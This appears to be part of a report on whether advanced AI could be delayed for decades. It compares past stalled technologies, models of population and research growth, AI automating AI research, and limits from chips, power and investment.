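In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Machine translation was the first disappointment. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that it was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and most American funding for it ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that methods which worked on toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Britain then stopped funding most of its AI researchers. The US defence research agency, DARPA, also reduced its AI funding, partly because Congress had told it to fund work with direct military use.

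Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s. Companies had started to buy expert systems, and in 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers. Britain and the United States responded with large programmes, which broadly fits the argument from rivalry. The second slump began around 1987. Businesses stopped buying the special computers that ran much AI software, because ordinary ones had become as fast and cost less. The market for expert systems also collapsed. DARPA cut its spending again, and Japan ended its project in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

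Each funding slump lasted roughly five to ten years, too short to count as a delay of decades on its own, but the abilities researchers had promised took much longer. Free machine translation became widely useful only in the 2000s, about forty years after the critical report, and the machine Simon predicted is already more than forty years late. The funding of the early 1980s did not deliver these abilities because neural networks were not yet ready for wide use. By 2026 they dominated the field, and AI had more funding than any technology described above.

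### One cause or several

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each cause contributed to each stall.

| Technology | Cost | Weak demand | Regulation | Technical difficulty | Lost or missing sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Main | Main | Partial | Partial | – |
| Supersonic airliners | Main | Main | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| People beyond low orbit | Main | Main | – | Partial | Main |
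| Cheap launch | (what stalled) | Main | – | Partial | Partial |
| Fusion | Partial | Partial | – | Main | Partial |
| Molecular nanotechnology | – | Partial | – | Main | Partial |
| AI, 1970s | – | – | – | Main | Main |
| AI, late 1980s | Partial | Main | – | Main | Partial |

Regulation is never the main cause of these delays, although people often blame it. It raised the cost of American reactors, but orders had already collapsed. It also shrank Concorde's market, but the plane was losing customers anyway.

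Only the stalls in molecular nanotechnology and 1970s AI come close to having a single cause. In both, the work was too hard for the methods of the time, and sponsors who saw no results spent their money elsewhere. The other stalls had at least two causes, which often made each other worse. For example, slower growth in demand delayed reactors, and each year of delay added to their interest costs.

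Removing one cause of a stall ended it only when that cause was sustaining the others. NASA's cargo contract gave SpaceX steady demand, which helped pay for a better rocket. That rocket lowered costs and brought in more customers. Faster permits do not start a similar cycle for American reactors if builders still need a decade and cannot keep to a budget. New money did not start one for AI in the 1980s either.

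### Two readings of the record

One can read these cases as evidence that stalls of several decades are common, even for technologies that informed people thought inevitable. Nuclear power stalled for longer than the two or three decades that count as a long delay, even though in 1975 it had government support, rival nations, many competing firms and a product that everyone bought. Those are most of the forces supposed to make the surge unstoppable.

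Apart from fusion, assemblers and journeys to Mars, the technologies on this list brought in money and stalled anyway. Reactor operators sold electricity, satellite operators paid for launches throughout the thirty years in which prices barely moved, and AI companies had paying customers in 1987. The opposite reading is that stalls happen to technologies that produce nothing that can be sold along the way, whereas AI can earn money at each step. It fits the three exceptions very well but the rest of the list badly.

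The second reading is stronger if it considers whether the next step pays for itself, rather than whether the last one did. A better reactor produces the same electricity as a coal plant, so its owner cannot charge more for it. A faster airliner saves a few hours, but few passengers will pay for that. A more capable AI system can do work that the previous one could not, so each improvement may open a new market. Developers can also release a new model within months and copy it at almost no cost, while a utility has to build each reactor separately. These differences make a stall like that of nuclear power less likely for AI. They would matter little if AI systems stopped improving despite further spending, or if improvements became too expensive for new markets to cover.

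We can't tell from either reading how often technologies stall, because all these examples are famous for having stalled. A list of successes would be just as easy to write. Forecasters also underestimate technologies. Nuclear Engineering International notes that US government projections of nuclear power for 2000 were consistently too low even as late as 1999, because nobody had foreseen how much longer and more efficiently the old reactors would run.

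A fairer test uses a list of forecasts made in advance. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had happened on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. AI belongs to this field, which had the best record, and that is a reason to think a long stall is less likely than the cases above suggest. The record offers only limited reassurance, because most of those computing forecasts required only cheaper and faster machines, while Simon's forecast from the same decade required an understanding of intelligence that nobody had.

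## Slower population growth and harder research

A shortage of new ideas would slow every field, including AI and uploading, whereas other technologies can still advance when reactors or rockets stall. Such a shortage may already have prevented one explosion of growth, which three researchers had predicted to the day.

### An infinite population in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for the world's population in the journal *Science*:

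N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The exact day was partly a joke, since the fit allowed an error of 5.5 years either way. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* mentions a story that von Foerster chose his own birthday.

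This kind of curve describes hyperbolic growth. Suppose a population of one million is 100 years from the date when the curve reaches infinity. It reaches two million after 50 years, four million after another 25, and eight million after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 100 years. A population growing exponentially that also took 50 years to double would reach only four million by the end. Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge produces the same hyperbolic growth when φ is 2.

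Von Foerster and his colleagues expected people to multiply in this way because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect and feed its members better. Animals compete for food, so a crowded animal population usually grows more slowly. They did not expect the human population to literally become infinite. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to population growth. The paper proposed cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

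| Year | Population on the 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For thirty years, the world's population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. The formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The population fell below the predicted level only in the mid-1990s, and in 2026 it is about 8.3 billion, according to Head Topics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

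The curve fit past data well, but that fit never firmly established when the curve would reach infinity. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, shows that a similar curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

### How the loop worked and why it broke

The economist Michael Kremer explained the hyperbolic pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model combines an old idea from Thomas Malthus, that population grows until it uses up the available food, with the idea that more people make more discoveries. In its simplest form, the amount of land is fixed and output is

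Y = A × N^α

where A is the level of technology, N is population and α is less than 1, because extra workers on the same land each add less. If people earn more than they need to survive, they have more surviving children, until income per person falls back to subsistence. If α is 2/3, technology that is 1% better eventually supports about 3% more people.

The second half of the model is an equation that Turchin and colleagues also use, in which technology grows at a rate of gN, where N is the number of people and g is a constant. Combining the two halves gives a population growth rate of gN/(1 − α). Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

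Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World, which had started with the most people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The model predicts this order, but five regions are a very small sample, and the dispute over Tasmanian tools applies here too.

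The loop depends on families responding to better technology by having more children. But during the twentieth century, as more children survived, parents began having fewer, especially once they lived in cities and could get contraception, as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the world's population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, roughly the cut that von Foerster's paper called for. Origo reports a United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

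People still produce ideas, but those ideas now raise incomes instead of population. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the fall in population growth as the cancellation of the singularity. He uses the word more loosely than this report does, since von Foerster's curve involved no intelligence greater than human. But a surge through AI or uploading would rely on the same loop, with machines or uploads in place of children. The population loop shows that such a loop can run for thousands of years, then break within a generation without a war, a ban or a shortage, and still not have restarted more than sixty years later.

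### Later dates from the same method

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted similar curves to population, world output and stock market indices. They concluded that all were heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, by which they meant an abrupt change to some new pattern of growth.

The ten-year margin on Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052 looks too narrow. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as end dates for the population curve, and all three captured the recent acceleration. When they estimated the date from the data using a simple curve, they got 2078 for population and about 2067 for two American stock indices. They reached 2052 with more complicated curves that add oscillations around the trend, and extra terms nearly always improve a fit. They also knew that population growth had peaked in 1970, at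 about 2.1% a year. They took the slowdown as a sign that the transition had begun, but growth would also have slowed if the trend had simply ended.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead divided history into periods of steady exponential growth with sudden changes between them. In round numbers, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If another change of the same size came, output might double every few weeks or even days. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within the next century, or by about 2100. His caution was right, because the pattern rests on only two transitions and is as consistent with a surge in 2095 as with one in 2045.

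David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) improved the statistics. He used estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and allowed for random shocks, so that a bad century could affect the centuries after it. The median date at which output became infinite in his model was 2047. Roodman treated this result as evidence that growth is unstable rather than as a forecast, and output in recent decades has grown more slowly than the model would have predicted.

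All these curves depend on very uncertain figures for the distant past. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to show steady acceleration. Growth may have been slow and irregular for millennia, then sped up once, with the Industrial Revolution. If so, history gives little reason to expect another acceleration by any particular date. The later curves also reach infinity about two decades after von Foerster's, partly because they include years in which growth had slowed.

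### More researchers for the same progress

Even if births had not fallen, each researcher might now achieve less. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compared rates of progress with the research effort behind them. They measured effort by dividing research spending by skilled workers' wages, which approximates the number of researchers.

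The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of roughly 35% a year. Sustaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year, or by half every ten years. Research productivity in the American economy as a whole fell by about 5% a year from the 1930s, while the number of researchers rose more than twentyfold. The paper reports similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine.

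One objection is that the result depends on how progress is measured. Doubling the transistors on a chip added a few thousand in 1971 and billions in 2014, so by that count each researcher achieved vastly more in 2014. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because steady economic growth is a constant percentage, and that is the right measure for asking whether such growth can continue. But a fall in this measure doesn't show that researchers have become less able or make smaller discoveries.

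Another objection is that the number of researchers may be a misleading measure of effort. A chip company's research budget includes work on things other than transistor density, and twenty teams may duplicate each other's results. Old fields may also yield fewer discoveries while new ones open. Bloom and colleagues looked for this last effect in data on individual firms, which can move into new products, and still found falling research productivity in most of them. The decline is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

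A standard model, which Jones published in 1995, separates the effects of duplication and difficulty. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it as

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output of new ideas. The larger β is, the faster research gets harder as technology improves. Technology's steady growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of L, so a constant rate of progress needs an ever-growing number of researchers.

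With λ equal to 1, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the American economy. Each doubling of chip density made the next about 15% harder, while each doubling of the economy's productivity makes the next about eight times as hard. Research can therefore get harder in every field, but at very different rates.

Harder research may help explain why economic growth has slowed. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon tracks total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour, schooling and equipment do not explain. In the United States, it grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994. Its growth rate then rose to 1% during the internet boom and fell to 0.4% in the decade after 2004. Gordon thinks that inventions such as electric light, running water and the combustion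 engine changed daily life in ways that can happen only once.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), arguing that Americans had used up the "low-hanging fruit" of free land, easy schooling gains and great inventions. Unlike Gordon, he expected new breakthroughs to end the slowdown eventually. Some critics reply that statistics miss the value of free online services, though Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the missing value was probably far too small to explain the slowdown. Others point out that factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so the gains from computers may also be delayed.

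Chips improved enormously during the slowdown in productivity because companies kept hiring enough researchers to make up for the growing difficulty of the research. The slowdown therefore does not show that AI will be late, but AI could be delayed if companies cannot keep hiring enough researchers.

### When the number of researchers stops growing

If the number of researchers, L, stays constant, progress continues but slows. Suppose productivity is growing by 1.3% a year and β is 3 when L stops rising. Productivity would then rise by 70% over the next century, compared with about 270% at the old rate.

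A falling population is worse. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones asked what would happen if people went on having fewer than two children per couple. The number of researchers would shrink towards zero, so the total number of ideas they ever produced would be finite. If λ is 1, technology could never exceed its present level by more than a factor of

(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. With β at 3, g at 2% and η at 1%, the factor is 1.9. Living standards would less than double and then level off, while the population slowly disappeared. Jones contrasts this "empty planet" with a world in which the population keeps growing and living standards rise without limit.

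Building on this result, MacAskill argues in *What We Owe The Future* that the world could enter a stagnation lasting centuries or longer if research keeps getting harder and the number of researchers stops growing. Governments have found birth rates very hard to raise. A single society that kept growing could end the stagnation, but he worries that countries are becoming more alike in culture and family size. He acknowledges that AI able to do research could prevent the stagnation.

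Slower population growth and harder research could plausibly stall technology in the twenty-second century, but they are a weak reason to expect a delay to a surge due by 2050. The UN projects that the world's population will keep growing until the 2080s. Countries such as India can also train many more of their people, so the number of researchers can rise for decades after births have fallen.

AI developers face a much earlier limit on hiring. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would employ nearly everyone on Earth after thirteen years. Research effort can't keep growing that fast for long, whatever happens to the birth rate, unless machines do more of the research.

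### AI as a population of researchers

Alexander suggests that AI could revive the old loop by turning money into researchers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh show that, in their model, output becomes infinite in finite time once machines can do enough of the tasks in both production and research, even without population growth.

"Enough" is the difficult condition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research that a fixed number of people could support with unlimited computing power:

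maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the research people would achieve without AI, and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task can replace work on another. If σ is 0, automating half of the tasks can at most double research output, and automating 90% can at most multiply it by ten. If σ is 0.5, the limits are four times and a hundred times. More efficient programs add AI workers, much like population growth, but the limit rises only if AI can do a larger share of the tasks.

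Most public measurements of how far this has gone come from Anthropic and concern its own AI system, Claude. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

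In March Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, which tests AI systems, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it has found people's answers to such questions unreliable. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

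Code output can rise eightfold while research output less than doubles. If AI makes half of a job eight times as fast and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when people could no longer review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

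In September Anthropic published an index of AI's role in its AI research, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be judging AI work. The rise over six months is still striking, even if the true share is considerably lower.

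People also still choose the research goals. In one experiment, Anthropic's AI agents achieved 97% of the possible improvement on a problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if people, chips and every other outside input stopped growing. That requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

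1. how much algorithmic efficiency improves for each 1% of extra research effort, where higher efficiency means reaching the same ability with less computing power;
2. how much research effort rises with each improvement in AI ability;
3. how much AI ability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

They estimate the first number at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last number at 6.5, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

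To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold increase in output reported in Anthropic's survey over the 16 points that the index rose after February 2025. This gives about 9% a point and a product of about 0.56, well below 1. If research is only twice as fast, the upper limit of Anthropic's August judgement, the gain is about 4% a point and the product about 0.28. They stress that all these inputs are uncertain and that the gain per point appears to be rising.

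A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still shorten a delay considerably. Suppose all outside inputs stop growing today, and efficiency starts from its present rate of tripling every year. A simple version of their model with constant returns gives roughly the following times to further improvement.

| Strength of the feedback | Years to 10 times the efficiency | Years to 100 times |
|---|---|---|
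| No help from AI | 8 | 90 |
| 0.28 (research twice as fast) | 5 | 34 |
| 0.56 (research four times as fast) | 4 | 14 |
| 1 (just self-sustaining) | 2 | 4 |

Without help from AI, a freeze in staff and computing power could delay a large improvement by most of a century. With AI feedback of 0.56, the delay is about a decade. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show why a small change in how useful AI is to researchers can matter more than a large change in the number of births.

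The feedback could also weaken later. Thorstad expects diminishing returns to limit self-improving AI much as they limit human research. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one a hundred times as efficient. Total cost falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the process AI has not improved. They call the result a growth spurt. Chalmers's worry about uneven abilities also applies, because AI can check its results quickly in coding but not in much other work.

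Feedback could be stronger if each new system can do tasks that held back the last one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that a larger, faster and more able automated workforce could overcome diminishing returns, but accepts that long training runs might limit the pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Phil Trammell of Epoch AI as arguing in July 2026 that a singularity could be late even after AI has automated research, because some work has to happen in sequence, however many researchers there are.

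If AI does replace human researchers, the birth rate and most other limits on how many people can work on AI research will stop affecting its pace. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected human time to "drop out" as a constraint once AI systems became good enough. Computing power was the limit participants raised most often, in 11 of the interviews.

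## Chips, energy and money as limits on AI

If AI systems did all of a company's research, the company would no longer be limited by how many researchers it could hire, but the systems and their experiments would still need chips. Making and running chips takes factories, electricity and money. A shortage of these could hold AI back for decades only if AI needs far more computing power than it has now and the supply of computing power stops growing for a long time.

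### Computing power and better algorithms

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting it until it predicts its training data well. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power, or compute, used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, whose training run is the largest on Epoch AI's list, took about 25 times as much.

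Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

The figure for algorithms is much less certain than the one for compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. A common estimate is threefold for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. The tenfold estimate covers all stages of training. Developers have published little about the size of their training runs since 2024, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is right.

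### A few factories supply everyone

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from the early 2010s that he has since updated, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that slower progress in chips would delay uploading most. A copy that has to reproduce what the brain does inevitably needs enormous computing power. An AI program might need much less, because programmers could find shortcuts that evolution missed, so slower progress in software and mathematics would delay AI most.

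Gwern thinks governments could slow progress in chips if they wanted to, because so few companies make them. Twenty manufacturers could produce chips at the 130-nanometre level, an old standard, but only five could at 20 to 22 nanometres. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2017 the head of GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, said a factory for 5-nanometre chips would cost $14 billion to $18 billion, and the next year his company gave up on the most advanced chips. Chipmakers could not easily escape regulation by moving into small hidden workshops, because chips made in small factories would be very expensive.

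He also doubts that Moore's law is as robust as its record suggests, because it held during decades when governments subsidised chip research and no major war reached the countries that made chips. He leaves open whether anyone should regulate chips, and notes that slower economic growth would cause deaths.

The industry has become more concentrated since then. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, but TSMC makes those too. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

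The other half of Gwern's argument now looks weaker. AI turned out to need vast amounts of computing power too, so slower chips would now delay both AI and uploading, though they would still delay uploading more if it needs better chips than AI does.

One reply to the claim that a chip shortage could last is that high prices attract other producers. Samsung and Intel already make fairly advanced chips, and China has invested heavily in its own industry since the United States restricted chip exports to it in 2022. Rising factory costs need not keep newcomers out, because even a $100 billion factory would pay for itself if it made transistors cheaply enough. But a newcomer needs years to build a factory and more years to learn to run it well, and some firms drop out of advanced chipmaking, as GlobalFoundries did.

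If chip production stopped, existing chips could support some further growth in AI, but they would be little help through a thirty-year shortage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the computing power then in operation, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A developer with OpenAI's share could therefore, in principle, increase its compute seven- to tenfold by taking over everyone else's. But chips wear out, and companies usually write off their servers after five or six years.

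The last reply, that algorithms would keep improving on the same chips, matters most for a long delay.

### A war over Taiwan

A war that stops Taiwan's factories is the most plausible way to lose much of the chip supply at once. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that such a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated the effect of losing the chips alone. A one-year stop in Taiwan would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue, by their estimate, and if the stop were permanent, other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace the lost factories.

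A world economy that lost 10% of its output would regain it in under four years at 3% annual growth. AI could take longer to recover, because today's AI chips are harder to make than most of the chips Taiwan produced in 2021, and engineers living in Taiwan have much of the skill needed to make them. The fighting might also cut off South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory for AI chips.

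Suppose, pessimistically, that the world gets no new AI chips for ten years. AI would arrive ten years late if that stopped all progress, and the delay would be shorter if algorithms kept improving. A war could therefore delay AI by most of a decade, but not by two or three decades unless the fighting spread or several countries decided not to rebuild.

### Power, memory and data in late 2026

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The increase from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page, to GPT-4 was about as large.

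| Possible limit | Largest training run it allows by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable waiting between steps of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is likely to run short first. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts (GW), even if chips become four times as efficient and developers save more power through simpler arithmetic and longer runs. The United States has enough generating capacity in total, about 1,200 GW, but getting 6 GW to one place is much harder because only the very largest power stations produce that much and they have other customers. A developer could split the run between sites or pay for new gas or solar plants, which would take three to five years to build. The equipment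 to power the chips would add only about 40% to their cost. A power shortage could delay a project by several years, but is very unlikely to delay it by thirty.

Power use has grown quickly since that study. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power use of the world's AI chips at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York State. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an April 2025 projection by Epoch AI that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 GW, two million chips and $200 billion.

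Memory could run short too. An AI chip spends much of its time fetching numbers, so it needs very fast memory beside it. Three companies make nearly all of this memory, and the 2024 study listed it as one of the two main bottlenecks in production. A shortage gives those companies a strong incentive to build more factories, but building them takes a few years.

Customers compete with researchers for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that customers' use of AI seems to be growing much faster than the supply of chips. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving customers, whose payments fund the next generation of models, and training those models.

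Estimates for training data span a factor of more than 3,000. The searchable web holds about 500 trillion words, and images, video and sound might triple the usable material. Nobody knows how much of it is good enough to learn from, or how far AI-written text could replace it. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. They also acknowledge that data could run short for some abilities and not others. For example, a program can generate endless coding problems and check the answers, but it can't do that for running a hospital.

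### The end of cheap transistors

For fifty years the chip industry supplied more computing power at almost no extra cost by printing smaller components, so that more fit on the same piece of silicon. Making components 29% smaller in each direction doubles the number that fit. After 25 doublings, each component is about 1/5,800 of its original width, and a chip holds 33 million times as many.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *The End of Moore's Law* that chip components could keep shrinking because a digital component only has to register yes or no. He compares it to checking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. The pile can be halved many times and still be a pile, but eventually only one grain is left. Chip components have come close to that point. They stopped getting cheaper even before they stopped shrinking. In 2012, a consultant whose figures Gwern reproduces estimated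 that each logic gate would cost more at 20 nanometres than at 28.

Chips still improve in other ways, and the end of easy shrinking may encourage new designs. Brooks argues that while ordinary processors were doubling in power every two years, unusual machines such as Japan's Fifth Generation computers were obsolete before anyone could perfect them. The main exception was the graphics processor, which companies developed for video games and which now runs most AI.

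These improvements are slower than Moore's law at its best. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, and training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. Together these account for growth of about 1.8-fold a year, so to reach fivefold growth, developers have had to multiply their spending on a run by roughly 2.7 every year. Once runs last about nine months, it makes more sense to wait for better chips and algorithms than to extend them further, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. After that, even more of the growth must come from spending.

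### When spending can no longer multiply

The leading AI developers have been increasing their compute faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. According to its latest figures, the computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If two developers that together have 20% of the world's compute quadruple it every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry.

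Annual investment in AI is already nearly $1 trillion, close to 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of them would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If AI investment kept growing by 70% a year while the world economy grew by 3%, it would pass 10% of world output in less than five years and equal all of it in a little over nine. Investment growth will slow before then, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

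Investors may slow the growth of AI computing power before chips or energy do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in September 2025 that companies unsure of their returns would invest in stages, checking the profits from each stage before paying for the next. Bigger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from the same year, expects exponential growth to continue until 2030. But it mostly concerns what is feasible, and it names a change in investors' mood as one of the most credible reasons for a slowdown, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

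Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower spending would cost. In their model, algorithms improve only through experiments, and experiments need compute. After a short adjustment,

growth rate of AI's time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, AI improves half as fast. They applied this to OpenAI's own spending plans, which slow down after about 2028. AI that can do a month-long task half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the same milestone comes seven years late. Later milestones slip further, because more of the work falls in the slow period.

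The model assumes that automated researchers could not speed up progress without more compute, so it leaves out the possibility that would shorten the delay most. It also fits recent progress imperfectly. Whitfill and colleagues started from time horizons that doubled every seven months. The AI Futures Project estimates a much faster doubling, every 4 to 4.5 months, although compute growth has not sped up to match. Something else, perhaps better training methods, must be contributing. Even so, a seven-year delay would be much shorter than a thirty-year one.

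### An illustrative freeze

A simple calculation gives a sense of what a much worse shortage would do. Suppose human-level AI needs R times today's effective compute, compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithms by a factor of a. The time needed is

years = ln R / (ln c + ln a)

Suppose R, the combined growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency needed for AI, is 1,000, an invented figure. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, AI arrives in about 2.5 years. If compute stops growing today and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, it arrives in about 6.3 years, a delay of less than four years. A 30-year delay would also require algorithmic progress to slow to about 1.24-fold a year.

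The conclusion that a freeze does little harm assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate and that 1,000 times is enough.

### Whether algorithms would slow down too

Past progress in algorithms happened while compute was growing quickly, and some of it may have depended on that growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small model, such as better ways to track word order, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

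Most of the traceable gains came from two changes that help large models more than small ones. The more important was the switch from an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Part of the apparently steady progress therefore came from a single discovery that became more valuable as budgets grew. These results come from models thousands of times smaller than today's, and the totals rely on extrapolation.

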